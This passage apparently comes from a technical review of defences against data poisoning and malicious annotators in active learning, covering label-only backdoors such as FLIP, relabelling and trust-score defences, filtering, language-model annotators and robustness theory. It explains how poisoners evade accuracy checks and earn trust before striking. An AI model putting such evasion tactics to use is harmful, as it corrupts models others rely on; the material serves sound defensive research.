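LABOR saves human effort by deleting many clean samples. In the CIFAR-10 test it removed 5,253 images, of which at least 4,753 were clean. The total looks low, because the clustering was only 82.5% accurate and should have put about 8,750 images in the wrong cluster. In a harder test on 100,000 photographs from 200 classes, LABOR removed 28,579 images, although only 10,000 were poisoned, and the attack success rate fell from 93.27% to 12.35%. Losing that many clean images might be unacceptable for a project with few examples of a rare class.

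Luo and colleagues designed LABOR for dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, for example, a ship image with a faint wave pattern belongs in the ship cluster and the classifier also classifies it as a ship, so LABOR keeps it. Luo and colleagues suggest pairing LABOR with an automatic detector for such cases. ABCS is one candidate because it doesn't need the image and the label to disagree. It could run on either the original dataset or the samples LABOR keeps, but there are no published results for either order.

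## What protects the labelled set when the annotator is the attacker?

A malicious annotator can give a false label to anything the learner sends him. If he is one of eleven annotators who share the work evenly, he labels about 9% of each batch under any selection criterion. The criterion affects only which images he sees and perhaps how much damage each false label does. The defender therefore needs to check the labels before the model trains on them.

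An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by falsifying a small share of its training labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. With false labels on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. FLIP's attacker could pick the best 1,000 images from the whole dataset, whereas an annotator in active learning can mislabel only the images they receive. Assigning images to annotators at random should make the attack harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

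Uncertainty sampling may help a malicious annotator hide. It selects samples that confuse the model, and Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, point out that such samples are also more likely to confuse people. A deliberately false label on an ambiguous image therefore looks like an honest mistake.

The attacker doesn't have to be a hired annotator. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists other routes, including tampering with the labelling software, working for a data supplier and controlling several crowd workers. Even the 2014 attack on linear classifiers seems to have depended on false labels, since *Adversarial Learning* notes that the annotator could mislabel the planted samples and calls this crucial to the attack's success.

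### Relabelling when accuracy drops

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, built a check into the active learning loop. Theirs still seems to be the only published test of a deep active learner against a malicious annotator. A round works like this:

1. The learner sorts the unlabelled pool into clusters by feature vector.
2. From each cluster, it takes the samples farthest from everything already labelled.
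3. Annotators label these samples, and the learner retrains. It also trains on altered copies of the labelled images, which cost no extra labels.
4. The learner tests the new model on a secured set, a small labelled set that the attacker cannot see or change.
5. If accuracy has dropped by more than a threshold ε since the last round, independent annotators relabel the new batch.
6. The learner discards every sample on which the relabellers disagree. If they agree with one another but not with the original annotator, it lowers its trust in him.

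The query rule in step 2 picks, from each cluster A, the sample x that solves

max over x in A of min over z in D of d(x, z)

where D is the labelled set and d is distance between feature vectors. This resembles core-set selection, but each cluster has its own quota.

To decide how many relabellers to use, Lin and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of h people gives the right label. If each is right with probability P₁, that chance is

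P = 1 − (1 − P₁)ʰ

Solving for h and rounding up gives

h = ⌈log(1 − P) / log(1 − P₁)⌉

An earlier study measured human accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 93.91%, which is an error rate of 0.0609. For P = 0.9995, the formula gives log 0.0005 / log 0.0609, or about 2.72, so the learner needs three relabellers.

### The price of unanimity

Under the formula, at least one relabeller is likely to be right, but the learner keeps a sample only if all of them agree. In a two-class task, three honest annotators with accuracy p disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 17.2% at 93.91% accuracy. Relabelling 100 samples would therefore take 300 extra answers, and the learner would discard about 17 of the samples.

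A majority vote would keep all 100 samples, with about one wrong label among them. Requiring unanimity would keep about 83, with almost no wrong labels. If the relabellers are honest, removing one error isn't worth losing about 17 samples.

Unanimity also gives every relabeller a veto. Suppose one of the three relabellers is the malicious annotator, who labels every airplane "frog", and the two honest ones each make mistakes 5% of the time. All three can agree on an airplane's label only if both honest relabellers get it wrong, so the learner discards at least 99.75% of the airplanes in the batch. If the learner draws three relabellers at random from the ten people who didn't supply the original label, and the attacker is one of those ten, he has a 30% chance of being picked. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they choose relabellers or whether the malicious annotator can be one.

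The cost grows quickly on harder tasks. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid nine or ten crowd workers per dataset to label 3,000 texts. The table applies Lin and colleagues' formula to the workers' average accuracy, on the assumption that they make mistakes independently.

| Task | Average annotator accuracy | Relabellers needed | Samples discarded |
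|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and frogs | 93.91% | 3 | 17% |
| Consumer complaints, six classes | 78.63% | 5 | 70% |
| News articles, four classes | 74.13% | 6 | 83% |
| Film plots, four classes | 56.50% | 10 | over 99% |

When annotators are less accurate, the formula requires more relabellers, which makes full agreement rarer. Real workers agree somewhat more often than assumed in the table, because they tend to find the same texts easy. The ten workers all agreed on the correct label for 9% of the news articles, compared with the 5% expected if their mistakes were independent. But all ten also mislabelled 89 of the 3,000 articles, and no amount of relabelling by the same group would fix those.

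Some disagreements aren't mistakes. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that several labels can be plausible for one text and that the variation is informative. A learner that discards every text with a disagreement would lose this information.

### Airplanes, frogs and one malicious annotator

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They simulated eleven annotators. One was malicious and labelled airplanes as frogs, while the others made random mistakes 5% of the time. They compared the method only with a learner that selected images at random and lacked the new defences. The target was 89% accuracy, which the model reached when trained on the full training set.

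Without an attack, the new method reached the target with 572 labels on average over 30 runs, compared with 1,186 for random selection. It was also more consistent, needing 672 labels in its worst run versus 1,536 for random selection.

With the malicious annotator, the new method still reached 89% accuracy using about 1,000 of the 3,000 training images. The annotator could have given many more than 1,000 labels if the learner relabelled many batches. Random selection never reached the target, and its accuracy stayed between 44% and 52% even with all the images.

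This collapse is hard to explain. If the annotators shared the work evenly, about 14% of the airplanes would be mislabelled, counting both the malicious annotator's labels and honest mistakes. With the rest labelled correctly, a model should still be able to tell airplanes from frogs. For comparison, Jha and colleagues' model lost less than two points when 2% of CIFAR-10 had false labels.

Giving the malicious annotator more of the work doesn't fully explain the 44% accuracy. Even if he had labelled every airplane, the model would have learned to predict "frog" every time and scored 50% on a test set that is half frogs. A fault in training, or in how the experiment assigned the labels, seems at least as likely a cause as the attack, so the gap between 89% and 50% probably exaggerates what the defence achieved.

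### Which part of the method helped?

The query rule, the relabelling and the altered copies added to the training data all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the gain. Without an attack, relabelling had little to correct, so the method probably needed fewer labels because of the query rule, the altered copies or both. Under attack, relabelling is the most likely cause of the recovery, because it is the only part that can replace or remove a false label. The altered copies could even increase the damage, since each copy of a mislabelled image carries the same false label.

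Two more sets of runs would do much to settle this. One would combine random selection with relabelling, and the other would use the new query rule without relabelling. If only the first recovered, the recovery would be due to relabelling. Lin and colleagues ran neither, and there seems to be no later replication.

They also tested poisoned inputs with honest, if imperfect, labels. The attack, called feature collision, makes an altered image x resemble an ordinary image b to a person and a chosen test image t to the network. It minimises

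‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the feature vector. Müller and Böttinger's attack works in much the same way, except that it steers every image towards one fixed vector.

Lin and colleagues produced 67 poisoned images, keeping only those that had already fooled the baseline model. The two learners ended with similar test accuracy, and the new method used about half as many labels. But the attack is targeted, so we would expect similar test accuracy whether or not it worked. To judge the defence, we would need to know how often the chosen images were misclassified and how many poisoned images each learner selected, and Lin and colleagues report neither.

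The query rule might do better against Müller and Böttinger's images, though it hasn't been tested on them. The images would all fall into one cluster, so with ten clusters and equal quotas they could make up at most a tenth of each batch.

### When a secured set misses the attack

A secured set is only as reliable as its labels. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that checking for a loss of accuracy works when the defender starts with clean data and the poison arrives later. A defender without clean data must pay trusted people to label some. Lin and colleagues allow for replacing the secured set every few rounds as the data changes, and each replacement gives the attacker another chance to insert false labels.

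The set also has to be large enough to make small drops in accuracy detectable. With 500 images and a model that is 89% accurate, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. A threshold much below that would often send honestly labelled batches for relabelling.

An attacker who spreads the damage over many rounds can stay under any reasonable threshold. If FLIP's 1.8-point accuracy loss were spread over ten rounds, each round would lose less than 0.2 points. Accuracy normally rises as the labelled set grows, so it might still rise every round, only a little more slowly. Comparing each model with the previous one can't reveal the attack. The defender would need an estimate of how accurate the model should be by now, for instance from a second model trained on labels from another group of annotators.

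Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare classes. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most β. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, illustrates this with traffic recordings, where trucks make up 2.7% of the clips. Relabelling 48 of the training trucks (about a quarter) as cars made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

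The experiment's results warrant caution. One run reportedly relabelled 192 trucks, but the training data contained only about 182. Always answering "car" would have scored about 84%, so the model was a weak classifier to begin with. The limit on lost accuracy holds despite these problems because it follows from simple arithmetic.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose this attack, and probably Lin and colleagues' attack on airplanes too. This check requires enough secured images of every class, but a random set of 500 traffic clips would contain only about 14 trucks. The check wouldn't expose a FLIP backdoor, because none of the secured images contains the trigger.

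Checking each label directly avoids waiting for accuracy to drop. Dey and Islam's audit, which compares an image with the average image of each class, could run on every new batch, using averages from a trusted initial set. It would add little computation, since in their tests computing feature vectors for 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the model once, and scoring the labels took under a tenth of a second. However, they ran it only on a finished dataset and didn't test relabelling.

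### Judging annotators by their record

Lin and colleagues don't give a formula for their trust score, and the only response to a low score they describe is checking on the suspect annotator. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, describes a simple working version of such a score. Eight crowd workers labelled each post. The researchers removed the answers of anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, and had those posts labelled again. Later they accepted only workers with at least 20 completed labels and an agreement rate of at least 50%.

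The researchers required workers to have an approval rating of at least 98% on the platform, but several prolific workers were still labelling posts without reading them, so the researchers needed their own filter.

A deliberate attacker would be harder to catch than these lazy workers. Lin and colleagues' malicious annotator labels every frog correctly and every airplane incorrectly. If half the images are airplanes, he agrees with an honest majority about half the time, so he easily clears the 25% threshold and might qualify for the approved list.

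An annotator using FLIP would have an even better record. The attack needs false labels on about 2% of the dataset, so an annotator who supplies a ninth or tenth of the labels could provide them all by mislabelling roughly one image in five. His accuracy would then be just under 80%. The honest workers in Totakura and colleagues' study averaged between 57% and 79%, depending on the task. The comparison is rough because those workers labelled text and FLIP attacks images, but it suggests that an accuracy score alone won't identify him as an attacker.

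A malicious annotator's false labels would be concentrated in particular classes. In the truck-to-deer version of FLIP, Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 mislabelled images, and 1,209 of the 1,500 false labels were "deer". Honest mistakes are usually more varied, so a defender can keep a table for each annotator showing how often they give each label to each class. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a standard method for estimating these tables and the true labels together.

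Protecting the labelled set from a malicious annotator normally requires several labels per sample, which active learning tries to avoid paying for. *REALM* (2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning a language model, and reports better results than combining the labels before training. It targets unreliable annotators, and an attacker who labels most samples honestly but mislabels a chosen few may still look reliable.

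Trust can also give an attacker more influence. Ahadi and colleagues' method, OLAS, chooses samples and annotators together and collects only one label per sample. It assumes that the defender knows each annotator's accuracy from past work, and it aims to minimize the worst expected error. This tends to send the most uncertain samples to the annotators with the best records. An attacker could work honestly until he earned a high score, then receive the samples with the most influence on the model, which no other annotator would label.

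Totakura and colleagues compared eight active learning methods using real answers from crowd workers. Methods that collected several labels for a sample tended to beat those that looked for the single best annotator, although no method was best on all three datasets.

### Filtering labels before choosing the next samples

False labels also distort sample selection. A method that aims to cover the whole pool counts the area around a labelled sample as covered, even if the label is wrong. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) corrects this with Noise-Aware Active Sampling (NAS).

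After each batch, NAS divides the labelled samples into probably clean and probably mislabelled. One of its filters trains three simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled set and rejects a label if fewer than half of the classifiers predict it. NAS ignores the rejected samples when it chooses the next batch. Suppose a mislabelled image represents 40 similar images in the pool. An ordinary coverage method would move on to another area, but if NAS has rejected the image, it counts the 40 as still uncovered and can pick one of them next.

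NAS improved several coverage methods on CIFAR-100 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet when 20% to 80% of samples had random false labels. A modified form of NAS gave a small improvement on a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by humans, where 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

Shafir and colleagues also tested the effect of selection separately from that of filtering, which the 2021 study did not do. They gave NAS and an ordinary coverage method the same perfect filter, which removed every false label before training, and NAS still did better. Selection can therefore help a learner recover from false labels once a separate filter has identified them.

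None of their tests included a malicious annotator, who can choose his mistakes. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which proposes a defence for the training stage, also distinguishes accidental label noise from labels chosen to do the most damage. Filters like those in NAS rely on mislabelled samples standing out from similar ones, but Dey and Islam warn that false labels close together in feature space can shield one another from detection.

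If the defender assigns work at random, a lone attacker is unlikely to label most of a group of similar images. With one malicious annotator in eleven, the chance of this for a given group of 15 is about 1 in 60,000. With three colluding accounts in eleven, it rises to about 3%, and a large dataset has many such groups. An attacker who controls the labelling software can set every label in any group, however the work is assigned.

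An attacker can also use NAS to waste labels. Each rejected label leaves its area uncovered, so the learner may return there, and the same dishonest annotator can mislabel the next sample too. Shafir and colleagues don't send rejected samples back for relabelling because they expect the same person to repeat the mistake, but they suggest reconsidering this when several annotators are available. Against an attacker, the replacement sample should also go to a different annotator.

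### Language models as annotators

*Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotators with five small language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each. A separate model, trained on 50 correctly labelled texts, combines their answers into one label. The learner compares this label with its own prediction from before it trained on the text. If they differ, the label gets less weight in training.

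Qi and colleagues report that disagreement is a good sign of a wrong label, and that their system performs about as well as one with human annotators on four text datasets. In active learning, however, when the learner picks a text because two classes are nearly tied, its prediction will be wrong about half the time, so the rule may give less weight to many correct labels on the texts that would help the learner most.

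Their tests covered ordinary mistakes, not attacks. With an automated annotator, an outsider may also be able to control the label by changing the input, which is largely not possible when the annotator is an honest person. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Trust Under Siege* with antivirus software, whose verdicts often serve as labels for training malware detectors. They inserted small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps, and the antivirus engines labelled the apps as malware. By modifying 0.015% of the training data, they could make the trained detector reject particular harmless apps that nobody had altered.

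A text in the pool might mislead a language model in a similar way. Using five models helps only if most of them aren't fooled, and small models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. Nobody seems to have tested this within active learning.

A defender could ask trusted people to recheck a random sample of the models' labels. If 2% of the labels were false, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Since models also make mistakes when no one is attacking, a single wrong label would be weak evidence of an attack, and the reviewers would need to look for a pattern, such as one class being repeatedly labelled as another.

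## What can be guaranteed about active learning from corrupted data?

Relabelling and filtering let some false labels through, so a learner may have to train on unreliable labels. Theorists have worked out how accurate such a learner can still be, and how many labels it needs, if the attacker's power is limited. The main results for labelled samples concern disagreement-based active learning. A disagreement-based learner keeps a set of candidate classifiers, rather than the single model that uncertainty sampling uses to score the pool, and requests a label only when the candidates disagree.

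The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it considers, and discards those that the labels contradict. Suppose samples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each classifier calls a sample positive if it is at or above that classifier's cut-off. The correct cut-off is 0.5, and after a few correct labels only the cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7 remain. The learner needs a label for a sample at 0.6, because the remaining classifiers disagree about it, but not for a sample at 0.2, which they all call negative.

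### How one false label does permanent damage

If the annotator wrongly labels the sample at 0.6 negative, the learner discards every cut-off up to 0.6, including the correct one. All the remaining cut-offs classify samples between 0.5 and 0.6 as negative, so the learner never requests another label in that range. Later correct labels can lower the cut-off to 0.6 but no further, and the final classifier gets 10% of samples wrong however many labels the learner requests. A learner that labelled 1,000 random samples would get about 100 from that range, and their correct labels would outweigh the false one.

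The number of labels that this kind of learner needs depends on the disagreement coefficient. Let h\* be the best classifier in the class, and let B(h\*, r) be all the classifiers that differ from it on at most a share r of samples. DIS(B) is the set of samples on which at least two classifiers in B disagree. The coefficient is

θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

In the example, the classifiers within r of the best one have cut-offs between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. They disagree on a fraction 2r of the samples, so θ is 2. A low coefficient means that the learner has fewer samples to query as it approaches the best classifier. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball, θ is at most π√d, where d is the number of features. This bound is about 9 for nine features and about 88 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

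### A more forgiving rule for discarding classifiers

In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) study an attacker who can change the labels but not the samples, and who must commit to a plan before the first sample arrives. Samples arrive one at a time, and the learner immediately decides whether to request a label. The corruption in a round is the largest change the attacker makes to the label probability of any possible sample. C is the total corruption over all n rounds, including those in which the learner requests no label.

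Chen and colleagues start from RobustCAL, an existing algorithm that allows for honest mistakes. It keeps every classifier whose error on the labels so far is within a margin of the lowest. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a small but steady corruption can eventually exceed it.

The proof is an example, and the following numbers fit it. Ambiguous samples, on which honest annotators split evenly between positive and negative, make up 64% of the data. Rare positives make up 1%, and ordinary positives the remaining 35%. Classifier A labels everything positive, while classifier B labels the ambiguous and rare samples negative. The attacker lowers the share of positive answers on ambiguous samples from 50% to about 47%.

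| Classifier | Error with honest labels | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A (the better one) | 32% | 34% |
| B | 33% | 31% |

RobustCAL eventually discards A. With only B left, there is no disagreement, so the learner queries no more labels and cannot recover even if the attacker stops.

Chen and colleagues widen the margin by half the share of samples on which the two classifiers disagree. A and B disagree on 65% of samples, which adds 32.5 percentage points to the margin, enough to keep A. The added amount depends on disagreement because false labels can change the difference between two classifiers' errors only on samples where they disagree. If they disagree on a share ρ of samples and the corruption is c per round, the difference moves by at most 2ρc. Here that is 2 × 0.65 × 1/32, or about four points, and the attack moved the difference by exactly this amount.

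The guarantee for this version holds if, at each of the algorithm's checkpoints, the corruption so far is at most an eighth of the number of samples seen. The final classifier's error then exceeds the best possible error R\* by at most ε plus a constant times R\*C/n. Using more samples allows a smaller ε. The learner needs about θ(R\*n + log n) labels, ignoring constants and further logarithms. If θ is 2 and R\* is 5%, it needs labels for roughly a tenth of the samples.

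An attacker can break the one-eighth condition with a small total number of corrupted labels by corrupting nearly all the early ones and then stopping. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm, CALruption, which never permanently discards a classifier. It estimates how much worse each classifier is than the best one, and requests labels less often where only classifiers that look poor disagree. In the cut-off example, the learner would still occasionally request the label of a sample at 0.55, and uncorrupted labels there would gradually restore the correct cut-off.

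CALruption gives more weight to labels it was unlikely to request, so a label requested with probability 10% counts ten times. It then takes a robust average of the weighted labels, which keeps a few heavily weighted ones from dominating. It works in stages, each about four times as long as the one before, so early corruption matters less over time.

Its guarantee holds however the attacker spreads the corruption over time, and the learner doesn't need to know the total. The error is within ε + 24C̄/n of the best possible, and the number of labels is about θ((R\*)²n + C̄), again ignoring constants and logarithms. C̄ is an adjusted total that includes a stage's corruption in full if it exceeds 1/32 of the stage's samples, and otherwise multiplies it by R\*. Suppose the corruption averages 1% and R\* is 5%. The corruption then adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the error if the attacker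 spreads it evenly, and at most 24 points if the attacker concentrates it in heavily corrupted stages.

The theorem's guarantee also needs a very large number of unlabelled samples. With the constants in the theorem, getting within ten percentage points of the best of 1,000 classifiers, with 95% confidence and no corruption, takes about 1.5 billion. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, so fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many.

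As a benchmark, Chen and colleagues analyse a learner that labels every sample and picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. They show that corruption raises its error by at most 8R\*C/n, plus terms that shrink as n grows. This is another reason to doubt the collapse of the random-selection baseline in Lin and colleagues' airplane-and-frog test. With about 14% of airplanes mislabelled and a best error of 11%, the bound is about 12 percentage points, but the baseline lost around 40. The comparison is only suggestive, because a deep network trained on 3,000 images doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

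These results cover a dishonest annotator who follows a fixed rule, but not an outsider who plants samples in the pool or an annotator who adapts to the learner's questions. Chen and colleagues left the adaptive case open.

### Certifying one prediction at a time

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies a stronger attacker, who can alter the inputs and labels of up to a fraction η of the pool. The attacker may know in advance which test input he wants the model to get wrong, and he can choose what to corrupt while the learner is requesting labels.

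A robustly reliable learner gives each test input a label and a corruption level. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true classifier is in the hypothesis class and the attacker has corrupted no more than that share of the data. When the learner can't certify a label, it abstains. Many earlier certificates guaranteed only that an attacker could not have changed the prediction, not that the prediction was correct. Balcan and colleagues point out that a model that answers "negative" to every input would always meet that weaker guarantee.

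When all the labels are available, the learner can compute the level by training twice. Suppose it has 1,000 labelled emails and a new one to classify. The best classifier that labels the new email spam makes 12 mistakes on the 1,000, and the best one that labels it legitimate makes 45. If the email were legitimate, the attacker would have had to corrupt at least 45 samples to produce this data. The learner therefore outputs "spam" and certifies that label against up to 44 corrupted samples, or 4.4%.

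No learner can do better in this setting without risking a false certificate. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a test input and on 20 of 1,000 training samples. An attacker who can corrupt ten samples can relabel ten of those 20 so that the data fits both classifiers equally well. Either classifier could be the true one, so any learner that certified an answer for the test input would be wrong in one of the two cases.

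The learner can certify a smaller proportion of inputs as the number of features grows. Balcan and colleagues calculate this proportion for linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a ball, with 1% of a large dataset poisoned. It is over 80% with nine features, but their formula gives no guarantee above about 230 features, which is far fewer than the number of pixels in a small photograph.

### How many labels the certificate costs

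The active version keeps every classifier that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far, where m is the number of samples in the pool. It goes through the pool in order and requests a label whenever the remaining classifiers disagree. The true classifier can be wrong only on the ηm corrupted samples, so it is never removed. With η set to zero, this becomes the rule from the cut-off example, in which one false label removed the best classifier. Allowing even one mistake would have kept the correct cut-off of 0.5.

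Up to constants and logarithms, the number of labels requested is at most

θηm + θd

Here θ is the disagreement coefficient, η is the largest share of the pool that the attacker can corrupt, and m is the size of the pool. The symbol d now stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the hypothesis class is by the largest number of samples its classifiers can label in every possible way.

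Suppose θ = 2, η = 0.01, m = 100,000 and d = 50. The first term is 2 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 2,000 and the second is 2 × 50 = 100, so the total is 2,100 labels, about 2% of the pool.

The omitted factors matter, though. For cut-offs on a line, where θ is also 2, we can count the labels directly. If nobody attacks, the learner has to label roughly the first 2,000 samples and then a steadily falling share of the rest, about 9,800 in all. The constants in the general proof are looser still, and in the example with d = 50 they raise the limit above 100,000 labels, which is no better than labelling the whole pool. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the number of labels grows than for setting a labelling budget.

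Doubling the pool doubles the first term, because the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the pool. Some of these label requests are unavoidable, since an attacker who knows which labels the learner will request could make the first ηm requests all fall on corrupted samples. Active learning therefore saves many labels only when η is small.

The guarantee holds even if the learner selects every poisoned sample. In the example, the attacker could corrupt 1,000 samples and get all of them labelled (a poisoned selection rate of 100%), and every certified prediction would still be correct. A defence can therefore limit the harm to the model without lowering the share of poisoned samples that the learner selects.

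The learner can use fewer labels on large pools by choosing samples at random, if the attacker must corrupt the pool without knowing the random choices. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of labels then no longer depends on the size of the pool. However, the learner certifies fewer predictions. With θ = 2, 1% corruption and a 1% allowance for sampling error, the share of predictions it certifies falls from 94% to 84%.

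### Finding fake accounts in a network

An attacker can also hide poison by changing how samples are connected. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a network to which an attacker adds fake members, such as false accounts on a social network. The attacker can add up to as many fakes as there are genuine members and connect them to one another in any way. The fakes can be linked to at most b genuine members, though each of those can have any number of links to fakes. This limit reflects the effort needed to persuade real people to accept fake accounts, which are themselves easy to create.

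The learner sees the whole network and can ask whether a particular account is fake, and the answer is always true. Its algorithm works like this:

1. It looks for a large group of accounts with few neighbours outside the group.
2. It asks about random accounts inside and outside the group to find out which side is mostly fake.
3. It removes the fake side and repeats the search on what is left.

If the fakes make up a sizeable share of the network, the number of questions is roughly b/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the number of misclassified accounts divided by the number of fakes. With b = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is about 500 questions. Some earlier methods for graphs need more questions as the number of links between fake and genuine accounts grows, and this attacker can add such links without limit.

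The guarantee requires every large part of the genuine network to have many neighbours in the rest of it. Otherwise, a village whose residents mostly know one another would look just like a group of fakes. To guarantee that at most 10% of all accounts are misclassified, each large part must have over a million times b neighbours, even before constants and logarithmic factors are included.

Unlike the other two results, this one identifies the corrupted items, and its algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. A defender might apply it to an image pool by linking images with similar feature vectors. Müller and Böttinger's images would form a tight group with few genuine neighbours, so the search might find them. But an ordinary class of images can also be a large group with few outside neighbours, which would break the condition. Photographs with a faint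 trigger would probably sit among genuine ones, making b large. The method also needs someone who can reliably tell whether an image is poisoned, and an annotator who only names what a picture shows can't do that for clean-label poison.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to deep networks

Chen and colleagues' algorithms and Balcan and colleagues' certificates both work by ruling out classifiers, but the training labels rule out very few of the classifiers that a large neural network can represent. For almost any new image, two settings of the network's parameters can fit all the training labels equally well, yet one classifies the image as a cat and the other as a dog. Because the remaining classifiers would disagree on nearly every image, a learner following Balcan and colleagues would have to abstain on nearly every test image and request a label for nearly every image in the pool.

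This flexibility also helps to explain clean-label backdoors. The true classifier agrees with every correct label, so in the theory no amount of clean-label poison can make a certified prediction wrong. In practice, a developer trains one of the many networks that fit the data, and the poisoned samples steer training towards one that responds to the trigger.

A developer could restrict the class by training only a linear head on fixed feature vectors, but Müller and Böttinger attacked this kind of system. Their images have matching feature vectors but different correct labels, which breaks the assumption that some classifier in the class gets every honest label right. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to classes with no perfect classifier. A certified prediction can then be wrong, but only if every classifier in the class with a low enough error on the uncorrupted data makes the same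 mistake.

Computation is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. It compares every pair of classifiers, about 500,000 comparisons for a class of 1,000. The certificates require finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is intractable for many classes. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear classifiers on certain well-behaved data distributions, but it uses a fully labelled dataset.

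The developer also has to choose η before active learning begins, usually without knowing how much of the pool is poisoned. If η is too low, the learner may certify wrong answers, and if it is too high, the learner requests more labels and abstains more often. Even when η is right, the learner doesn't identify the poisoned samples, and they stay in the labelled set. The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary network later trained on the same set.
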